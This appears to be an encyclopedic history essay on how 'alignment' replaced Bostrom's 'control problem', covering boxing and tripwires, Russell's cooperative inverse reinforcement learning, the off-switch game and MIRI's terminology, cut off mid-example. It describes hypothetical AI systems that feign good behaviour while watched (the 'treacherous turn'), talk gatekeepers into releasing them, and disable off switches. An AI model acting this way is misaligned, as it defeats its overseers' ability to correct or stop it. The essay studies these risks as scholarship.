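# How "the alignment problem" replaced "the control problem", 2015–2019

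## What "the control problem" meant in 2014

In 2014 "the control problem" was a leading name for the question of how people who build a very capable AI system can keep it from acting against them. By 2019 many researchers working on that question called it "alignment" instead. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the older phrase. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used it much more broadly than the word "control" suggests.

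### The worry about superintelligence

Bostrom's working definition of a superintelligence was any intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every field of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. The definition does not depend on how the intellect works or whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom thought a machine might become superintelligent suddenly through an "intelligence explosion", in which a system good enough at AI research improves its own design, the improved version does the same job better, and the cycle repeats. He did not claim that this was close.

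People wrote about control before the book was published. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, read that condition as an early hint of the risk.

People feared that a capable system would pursue a goal its makers did not intend. The standard illustration is Bostrom's machine with the trivial task of making as many paperclips as possible. In Burden et al.'s retelling, the machine finds that it can make more of them by turning the whole Earth into a factory. It also has a reason to stop human overseers from interfering, because interference would lower the total. Changing the order does not obviously help. If told to make one million paperclips and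 then shut down safely, the machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it keeps counting and may turn the planet into counting equipment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, described the same fear in more technical terms at the end of 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a forum notice with an extract from the agenda, lists three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct the inevitable mistakes in its early versions.

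Some reviewers thought the danger overblown. Brian Clegg objected that people could always pull the plug, if necessary at the power station, and Kevin Kelly argued that engineers would simply reprogram a system whose decisions they disliked. Both objections appear in *Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 post for a weekly online reading group on the book. Bostrom holds that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, which leaves little room for either remedy. *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, a journal article, accepts that there is a control problem to solve but disputes the odds of disaster. It argues that it is rational to assume that somebody will solve the problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI.

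### Two principal–agent problems

The shortest definition, in the preface, is "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". In chapter 9, titled "The control problem", Bostrom asks how the sponsor of a project can make sure that the superintelligence it produces will realise the sponsor's goals. He divides this question into two using the economic concept of a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest but cannot be sure that the agent will.

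In the first principal–agent problem, both parties are human. The sponsor has to trust the scientists and programmers who build the system. For example, an engineer on a government-funded project might secretly alter the code so that the finished system will obey him. Bostrom regards this as a familiar problem with familiar remedies, such as background checks, good version control and several independent auditors. These remedies slow the work down, so a team that believes it is in a close race may skimp on them.

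In the second principal–agent problem, the agent is the superintelligence itself. This problem can arise even if every engineer is loyal. Bostrom describes what could happen if a project gave its system the goal of maximising the balance of pleasure over pain. The system would mass-produce the most efficient circuitry that satisfies its definition of pleasure, leaving out memory, perception and language as unnecessary. If the definition were slightly wrong, it would fill the universe with computations that feel nothing. Background checks on the engineers would not prevent this. Ordinary testing is little better, because a system capable of strategic planning can behave well while its makers are watching and change course once it is powerful, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". He therefore insists that a method of control be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

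Bostrom is not quite consistent about which of these is "the control problem". In the running text he divides "this control problem" into both parts. In the summary at the head of the chapter, and in an exhibit comparing the two, he uses the name only for the conflict between the project and its machine. Readers at the time also differed. *Superintelligence 13* divides the control problem into two parts, while John Danaher's August 2014 account for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, focuses on the unique principal–agent problem that comes with building a superintelligent AI. The narrower use fits the chapter better, since every method Bostrom goes on to examine works on the machine and none works on the project's staff. In that use, the control problem is how a project can ensure that the superintelligence it is building will not harm the project's interests.

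Those interests need not be good. In Bostrom's account, the sponsor could be anything from a single individual to humanity as a whole. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem under this definition.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two classes. Capability control limits what a superintelligence can do. Boxing lets it affect the world only through narrow, monitored channels, incentive methods place it in an environment that rewards good behaviour, stunting restricts its intellect or its information, and tripwires shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. Motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. Direct specification writes goals or rules into it, domesticity gives it modest ambitions, indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out the right standard, and augmentation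 starts from a mind with acceptable motives, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

The word "control" most readily suggests boxing, or confining the system. Physical boxing keeps the system away from robot arms and anything else it could act with. Bostrom would add a metal mesh to block radio signals, which a program might manage to send by shuffling the electrons in its own circuits. Informational boxing restricts what leaves the box, if necessary to single yes-or-no answers. Its weak point is the person who reads the answers, whom a superintelligence may persuade or trick into letting it out. Tighter boxes are also less useful, and a completely isolated machine would have no effect on the world. Bostrom recommends physical confinement only as "icing on the cake".

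Capability control can also depend on the system's goals. One incentive scheme rewards the system with secret number sequences, called "cryptographic reward tokens", that its makers have built it to desire. The first token is worth 99 percent of all the satisfaction the system can ever have, the second 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Suppose the system believes that defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1 percent. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent of the maximum, even if no second token ever arrives. Defection is worth at most 98 percent, if losing one token means losing all the later ones. The system therefore cooperates, provided that it trusts its operators to deliver the tokens. Because the scheme works only if the system has been built to want the tokens, Bostrom presents it as a mixture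 of incentives and motivation selection.

"The control problem" thus covered giving a system good goals as well as containing it. Bostrom calls direct specification the most straightforward approach to the control problem. He opens chapter 12, on how to get values into a machine, by calling capability control "a temporary and auxiliary measure" at best, and says people will have to master motivation selection unless they mean to keep a superintelligence confined forever. In the same chapter, he imagines a programmer who intends to solve the control problem by giving an AI a worthwhile final goal, such as human happiness. The fable at the front of the book, where the phrase first appears, is about sparrows who want to learn how to tame an owl, rather than cage it, before they bring one home.

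Bostrom's readers in 2014 also counted both capability control and motivation selection as solutions to the control problem. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, for example, one participant asked whether there were any others. The post itself suggests that boxing, stunting and tripwires only delay a superintelligence, much as a slowdown in AI research would, and leave the world vulnerable to the next system whose makers are less careful.

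Some later writers use the phrase more narrowly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, separates a narrow control problem (how humans can remain in control of a superintelligence) from a wide one (how to make sure that AI turns out well by human lights), and cites Bostrom's chapter for the narrow sense. That sense fits only half of the chapter, because Bostrom would also have counted an unconfined superintelligence that acted well because it had the right values as a success, whether or not anyone could still give it orders. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, treats alignment and control as two distinct problems, which makes four outcomes possible, three of them failures. The least bad failure is a system that humans can no longer control but that still promotes their welfare. In 2014 terms, that comes close to a solved control problem. Reading the 2025 usage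 back into the earlier period would wrongly suggest that the field had thought only about containing AI until "alignment" introduced the question of its goals.

### Other names in use

"The control problem" had competing terms, the oldest of which was MIRI's "Friendly AI". MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realised that the values of such a machine would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent mind would require. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction from May 2001, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans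 and humanity. MIRI used the term both for such a machine and for the study of how to build one.

The institute had already chosen its own name with its audience in mind. When Singularity University took over the institute's annual conference, the two organisations agreed that the institute would change its name to prevent confusion. It chose a deliberately bland one, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". MIRI (2013) reported that researchers it consulted could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

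"AI safety" was the umbrella term, and Bostrom used it when he wrote of the agency problem "at the heart of AI safety". It also described a group of people. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a January notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, announced that more than 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed a public letter. It listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser as safety researchers. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research that month, explaining that "AI safety is important", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

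The letter itself used a different phrase, "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) followed the institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early January. It called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and a longer companion document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of such research. People who built AI were willing to put their names to this wording. When AI Magazine published the letter as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), the listed authors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind.

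These names were not exact synonyms. Bostrom's "control problem" concerned superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues wanted research ranging from economics and law to computer security, much of which would be worth doing even if superintelligence never came. "Friendly AI" described both the machine people hoped for and the difficulty of getting it. "Alignment" was only just coming into use. Russell had begun to speak of aligning machines with human values, and MIRI adopted the word in December 2014.

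### Three senses of displacement

The claim that "alignment" displaced "the control problem" can mean three things. People may only have adopted a new word for the same problem, as when a researcher renames a blog but keeps its definitions. The scope of the problem may have changed, with the new term covering issues that Bostrom's did not, such as the conduct of systems far short of superintelligence, or excluding some that his did, such as boxing. Or researchers may have come to prefer another method, and given up limiting what a system can do in favour of shaping what it tries to do.

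Any of these changes could have happened without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Dated titles and announcements are enough to establish a change of word. A change of boundary shows in definitions and in what the people who use a word count as their own work. A change of method shows in the research itself. Bostrom already ranked motivation selection above capability control under the old name, and a researcher in 2014 who preferred to work on goals could call that work on the control problem. The word "alignment" may suggest work on goals and "control" work on restraints, but that isn't enough to credit the new word with a change of method.

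## Stuart Russell's "value alignment" and his return to "control"

The word "alignment" entered this debate as part of the phrase "value alignment", which people often credit to Stuart Russell. Russell wrote the standard textbook on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He was using the phrase in public by November 2014, and in 2016 he and his colleagues formulated value alignment as a mathematical problem. In 2019, however, he gave his book *Human Compatible* the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

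### An earlier use of the phrase

Shapiro and Shachter wrote about value alignment before Russell did, in *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They began with the principal–agent problem, as Bostrom later did, and put a machine in the agent's place. Their machine could sense and do only a few things, so it did not represent a problem in the same terms as its user. They identified the conditions necessary for the user to trust the machine and proved that it is always possible to create them.

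They wrote the paper for *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium held by AAAI, one of the main scientific societies for AI. Other speakers there discussed an assistant for car drivers and learning systems for time-critical missions. Few researchers cited the paper, and the phrase did not catch on.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's first known public use of the phrase was in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, published by the online magazine Edge on 14 November, argued that fear of machines taking over was a myth with much in common with religion. He thought the danger lay in devices that can do physical harm, such as small killer drones, and that it mattered little whether a program or a group of teenagers directed them. Edge invited comments, and Russell contributed a short essay called "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the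 physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", within a day of which Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell agreed that many arguments for alarm were poor, especially those in which machines become conscious and turn evil. His own argument, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, assumes only a machine that is very good at making decisions. Such a machine chooses whatever scores best on its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. People write that rule and may leave out something they care about. A capable machine will also try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Russell added that small omissions can do great damage because a system optimising an objective that mentions only some of the variables it can affect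 will often push the others to extreme values.

His remedy was to change the aim of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported this in December as a call for researchers to rethink their goals. Russell compared the task to containment in nuclear fusion, which physicists treat as part of making fusion work. He also wrote that engineers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate around people, so his phrase covered more machines than Bostrom's from the start. In a later answer on Edge, he gave domestic robots and self-driving cars as examples and said they would need to share a good deal of the human value system.

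### "Control" in the 2015 research priorities

Russell did not stop using "control" when he began to write about alignment. With Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, he wrote the research priorities document that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. In the version that AI Magazine published late that year, "Control" is a heading twice, once under short-term research and once under long-term research. "Alignment" is not a heading at all. Both parts sort the technical work in the same way:

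| Heading | Question | Example from the long-term list |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a system stays safe as it modifies itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | "Aligning" the values of powerful systems with human ones |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | "Containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Systems that do not resist being shut down |

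This "control" is much narrower than Bostrom's, since Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put good goals mainly under validity and confinement mainly under security. Their short-term section on control covers vehicles, weapons and how a person takes over from an automatic system. The long-term section covers how people can still deactivate, repurpose or alter a very capable system that has reasons to prevent them. Alignment and control are therefore separate tasks in this document, and researchers need control in case they fail at alignment.

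Russell and his two co-authors put the word "aligning" in quotation marks, which suggests that they did not expect readers to know it. They cite two MIRI reports at that point, one of them MIRI's agenda on "aligning" superintelligence. These citations count against reading the document as evidence that Russell gave MIRI the word.

### Who coined the name

Participants have given conflicting accounts of where the word came from. A MIRI staff member wrote years later that Russell and MIRI were both looking in 2014 for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem", and that both disliked Bostrom's "the control problem". In this account, Russell then proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and MIRI liked it. The staff member based the account on a brief talk with Yudkowsky and advised readers to treat it with caution. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, skimmed it and said it did not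 quite match his memory.

Russell seems to have denied coining the name. A commenter on an internet forum, who had co-hosted an event where Russell spoke, reported asking him about it and being told that he had not. This account is also second-hand, and the commenter did not record exactly what he asked. In a recorded talk, Russell introduced "the value alignment problem" with the words "in modern terms, we call this", as if the phrase were already in general use. However, in *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, an attendee at a conference on beneficial AI named Russell as the source of the phrase.

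The two accounts can both be true, because Russell could have recommended a phrase he did not invent. The 2002 paper shows that he did not coin "value alignment", but whether he suggested the shorter "alignment" to MIRI is harder to establish. The same MIRI staff member found that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, within days of the Edge exchange. Some earlier drafts had already described systems as "reliably aligned with the intentions of [their] programmers". The dates fit a suggestion from Russell, but they would fit equally well if he had picked up the word from MIRI, or if both had taken it from the ordinary sense of "aligned", so the only evidence that favours Russell as the source is the participants' memories.

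### Value alignment as a game

In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley paper Russell co-authored, formally defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

The name builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell had worked on since 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches somebody act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in trying to solve value alignment by having a robot infer people's reward function this way and adopt it. First, a robot that learned from watching people in the morning that they want coffee would try to get coffee for itself, which nobody wants. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were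 watching, whereas someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

Their game corrects both faults. They write it as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where the symbols have these meanings:

- M is the game as a whole.
- S is the set of possible states of the world. A single state is s.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. On each turn the human chooses aᴴ and the robot chooses aᴿ.
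- T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the two actions.
- Θ is the set of preferences that the human might have. Her actual preferences are θ, which she knows and the robot does not.
- R is the reward function. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the number that both players receive when they take those actions in that state, given her preferences.
- P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities, so the robot begins with a reasonable guess.
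- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

Each turn, both players see the state of the world, act, receive the reward and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted reward. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so it has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

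A small example in the paper, with numbers filled in here, shows why teaching matters. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, probably around 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

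Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the two-player game can be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the calculation far easier than for cooperative games in general, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described solving these games as intractable until then and offered an exponentially faster method. It also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a source for "the value alignment problem", which shows how quickly the new name was applied to earlier work.

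The definition is narrower than Bostrom's problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must supply incentives because an employee has their own desires. They argue that a robot has no desires of its own, and that misalignment arises entirely because the human knows something the robot does not. (Their survey of principal–agent research goes back to 1975 but does not mention Shapiro and Shachter, which is slight evidence that Russell had not taken the phrase from them.) Their argument holds for the robot in the game because the rules give it the human's payoff. A system heading for Bostrom's "treacherous turn" has a different payoff, so the game does not describe it. The paper shows how a machine with the right kind of objective should behave, but not how to build one.

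### The off switch

The best-known use of this framework concerns whether a machine would let people turn it off. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, and some of Bostrom's reviewers thought this would be enough. Russell replied that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tested this reasoning with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

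A robot considering an action has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action to her and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
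|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once gives (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which gives (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, so it waits and gains 4, the expected loss that her veto prevents.

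Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this gain Δ and define it for any set of beliefs:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, which is 6 in the example, and the second is the value of the better alternative, which is 2. They prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This resembles the familiar result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational person worse off in expectation. By pressing the switch or leaving it alone, the human tells the robot whether the action is good.

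A robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from her. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it has no particular reason to leave the switch alone. If it also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot does better to disable the switch. Russell had warned about such a machine in 2014. He and his co-authors attribute its behaviour to certainty about its objective, and they did not need to give it a survival instinct to produce that behaviour.

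To defer, the robot must be uncertain and must also believe that the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If lightning tripped the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would act. Human mistakes also make waiting less valuable. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, whichever way the action would turn out, waiting is worth 5, which still beats 2. But if the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting for the same human is worth 8.5, so it acts. In this simplified case, the robot defers only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone,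 where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The robot's objective must be the human's interests, and its uncertainty about them must include the possibility that the action is bad. The human must understand the proposal and judge it well enough, and her veto must arrive in time to stop the action with little loss. If a machine learns enough about people to become confident, its incentive to defer shrinks, which is dangerous only if the machine is wrong.

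Later papers examined the weakest of these assumptions, that the human is rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, and finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational one leaves it alone only if the robot is uncertain. The 2025 paper also assumes that both players know the robot's starting beliefs, which it calls unlikely in practice. Neither paper overturns the original result, but together they show how much the robot's safety depends on the human's competence.

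### The return to "control"

The off-switch game is as much about control as about alignment, because a robot with the right objective leaves people in charge. By the time *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, Russell preferred to describe the whole subject in terms of control. In July he had said in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* that people will need to know how to control the AI systems they are trying to build, or face catastrophe if they succeed. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), the host repeatedly spoke of "the AI alignment problem", while Russell spoke of "the control problem". He distinguished it from the misuse of AI and from people becoming so dependent on machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation.

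In the same interview, he said that the phrase "value alignment" might have misled people by suggesting that the aim is to build machines with values identical to human ones, or to put the right objective into them. Russell thinks this is impossible, partly because people do not fully know their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he cannot tell a machine whether he likes it. A machine therefore has to treat the objective as uncertain, which makes it ask permission and allow itself to be switched off.

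Russell makes a related complaint about the word "value" in the book, in a passage Gardels quotes at length in *Human-Compatible AI*. In economics and AI, value is a technical term for how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise", but in everyday speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas. Critics who took the word in its everyday sense asked Russell whose values he would put in and what gave him the right to choose. He replied that putting in values was the mistake he wanted to avoid, and that it is better to speak of human preferences. He wants machines to learn to predict what each person would prefer and to account for the uncertainty in their predictions.

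Russell's own earlier wording had made this misunderstanding easy. The abstract of the 2016 paper on the game begins by saying that a system must "align its values with those of the humans in its environment". The body then explains that the robot should not adopt human wants, and should keep one fixed aim, to serve the human. Russell's view of the solution had therefore changed less than his description of it.

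These misgivings explain why he might drop "value alignment", but not why he chose "control". He gave no reason for the subtitle in the October 2019 interview. He comes closest to giving one in *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. There he quotes Turing's prediction that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control", and describes the resulting difficulty as how to retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He calls this "Turing's problem of control". He had given much the same answer when asked about "the control problem" in the AI Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*. The word may have appealed to him because it names what people stand to lose, and because Turing and Bostrom had used it, but he does not say so. If the MIRI account is right that he disliked "the control problem" in 2014, he had evidently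 changed his mind.

Russell kept the same method when he changed the name. In 2016 he and his colleagues had presented the game as a definition of value alignment. The 2022 essay presents the same game, which he now calls an "assistance game", and the same result about the off switch as progress on the problem of control. He did not reject the word "alignment" either, since the essay still describes dangerous objectives as "misaligned with human benefit". His stated objections were to "value", and he could have met them by dropping only that word, as MIRI had already done for its own reasons.

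## How MIRI went from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

At MIRI, "alignment" mainly replaced "Friendly AI". The institute declined to adopt the rival name "the control problem". It dropped the word "Friendly" first and "value" later. "Friendly" had been in use since the institute's beginning. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

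### The 2014 agenda

MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" between 23 October and 20 November 2014, while it was drafting a research agenda. These dates rest on one staff member's reading of the drafts years later, though that is better evidence than memory. One later commenter noted that earlier MIRI papers had occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, as one choice of wording among many.

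*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI released the finished agenda on 23 December 2014 and repeated the definition in the accompanying notice, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

This definition leaves out the domestic robots and self-driving cars that Russell's "value alignment" covered, because they are not smarter than people. It also sets two separate requirements, the first of which is reliability. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A more intelligent system could surprise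 its makers in more dangerous ways.

The second requirement is that the goals be good. A superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects. It might do this even if it were clever enough to understand what its makers meant, just as people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

Four of the agenda's six research topics are about reliability. The fifth is how to build a system that lets its programmers correct it, and only the sixth is how a system could learn what to value. So from the start, "aligned" described a programme in which values were a small part of the work.

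Soares and Fallenstein did not yet use "alignment" consistently. At one point they look for a design that is "alignable in the first place", which suggests that alignment means being steerable towards some goal or other. Elsewhere they write that a reliable design that tolerates mistakes is beneficial only if it is also aligned with human interests. There, alignment means only the remaining task of giving the system the right goals.

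Neither "Friendly AI" nor "the control problem" appears in the body of the agenda. The absence of "the control problem" is more striking, because Soares and Fallenstein cite Bostrom's book throughout. They even cite chapter 9, "The Control Problem," when they discuss how hard it would be to restrict what a superintelligence can do. They do not explain why they avoided the phrase.

### Why MIRI gave up "Friendly"

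The agenda gives no reason for the change from "Friendly" either. MIRI staff explained it years later in comments on internet forums. One wrote that the institute wanted a term that sounded more neutral. MIRI had always meant "Friendly AI research" to cover the full technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe and possible to aim, but the word "Friendliness" made it sound like only a problem of loading the right values into a machine.

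The longer comment, which says that Russell suggested the new name and that he and MIRI both disliked "the control problem", adds that the field was becoming established by 2014. Soares, who had co-written the agenda, did not say where this account differed from his own memory. Another forum user remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field before people called it alignment, but did not link to the post.

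Older documents support part of this testimony. MIRI's 2001 definitions concerned what an AI does and whether its actions benefit people, whatever its motives, so the claim that "Friendly" suggested something narrower than MIRI meant is sound. MIRI plausibly also worried about how the word sounded to outsiders, since it had chosen a bland name for itself in 2013 for much the same reason.

The December 2014 definition fits the testimony less well. If MIRI wanted to stop people from thinking the whole problem was about values, "beneficial goals" was an odd phrase to base the new definition on. A dangerous machine that does only good because its makers have confined it arguably meets the 2001 standard, which concerns actions, but it fails the 2014 standard, which concerns goals. The neutral meaning that staff remember wanting appears more clearly in what MIRI published a year later, so they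 may have attributed some of that later meaning to the original decision.

### Aiming a rocket at the Moon

On 31 December 2015, the last day of its winter fundraising drive, MIRI published *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, in which Soares explained what the institute's researchers do. He thanked Yudkowsky for the idea behind the post.

Soares imagines a civilisation that has learned to fly without first working out calculus or the motion of the planets, and now wants to land people on the Moon. Some engineers have to build a rocket powerful enough to leave the Earth. Others do safety engineering, keeping the rocket from exploding and the crew alive. Somebody has to choose a landing site, which he calls target selection. "Rocket alignment" is finding a path that ends at that site.

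Soares thinks the first researchers on rocket alignment should start with a much simpler question than how to reach the Moon, since pointing a rocket at the Moon and launching it would not work. They could ask, for example, how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. People who cannot solve this simplified problem do not understand orbits well enough to plan a real flight, even though a practical engineer might object that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons.

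The comparison was partly a defence of MIRI's abstract research. One of its main subjects was logical uncertainty, or how to reason about the consequences of what you know before you have had time to work them all out. Soares defended the subject's relevance to safety, which is not obvious, by arguing that the best theories of rational agents assume an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. An engineer relying on those theories is like a navigator whose mathematics allows only straight lines.

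In the post, AI alignment means working out how people could, in principle, steer a powerful AI system "towards a specific goal". The definition no longer includes the word "beneficial". Soares uses the term "target selection" for deciding what people should use a powerful AI for, which he considers important but not MIRI's main focus.

Soares's test of success shows how far the meaning of "alignment" had moved. Suppose researchers had an extremely powerful computer, with access to the internet, an automated factory and a great deal of money. If they could program it to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, he thinks they would have completed a large share of alignment research. By the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip example, that machine would be a disaster. It would not count as "aligned" under the definition Soares had helped write a year earlier,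 because making endless diamonds is not a beneficial goal.

Soares did not think that steering an AI towards diamonds would make it safe, but he argued that learning to steer an AI at all is harder than the additional step of steering it towards the right goal. However, the 2014 agenda notes that researchers can define diamond by its atomic structure, whereas human goals involve high-level notions such as "flourishing humans". The additional step may therefore be harder than the comparison with a rocket suggests.

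The post also treats alignment as a field that other institutions could join. Soares hoped to see alignment teams grow at MIRI, Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The word "alignment", which in 2014 had described a property of a system and the work needed to achieve it, was now also the name of a field that people could fund and staff.

### Yudkowsky's Stanford talk

Yudkowsky used "alignment" in the title of a public lecture at Stanford on 5 May 2016. On the page for the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate. Hardly anyone would object to that goal on moral grounds, so the example separates the difficulty of directing a machine from the difficulty of choosing its values.

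MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of a lecture whose main example is a robot that has to fill a cauldron, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out everything else that people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. The robot can also never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring, like the machine that keeps counting its paperclips. Yudkowsky said that people are doing "AI alignment theory" when they ask how to fix the mismatch between the score and what people care about in a way that will not break later.

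He then considered adding a button that suspends the robot. The obvious design gives the robot one score while the button is off and another once somebody has pressed it:

- U_normal is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise.
- U_suspend is 1 if the robot has safely suspended itself and 0 otherwise.

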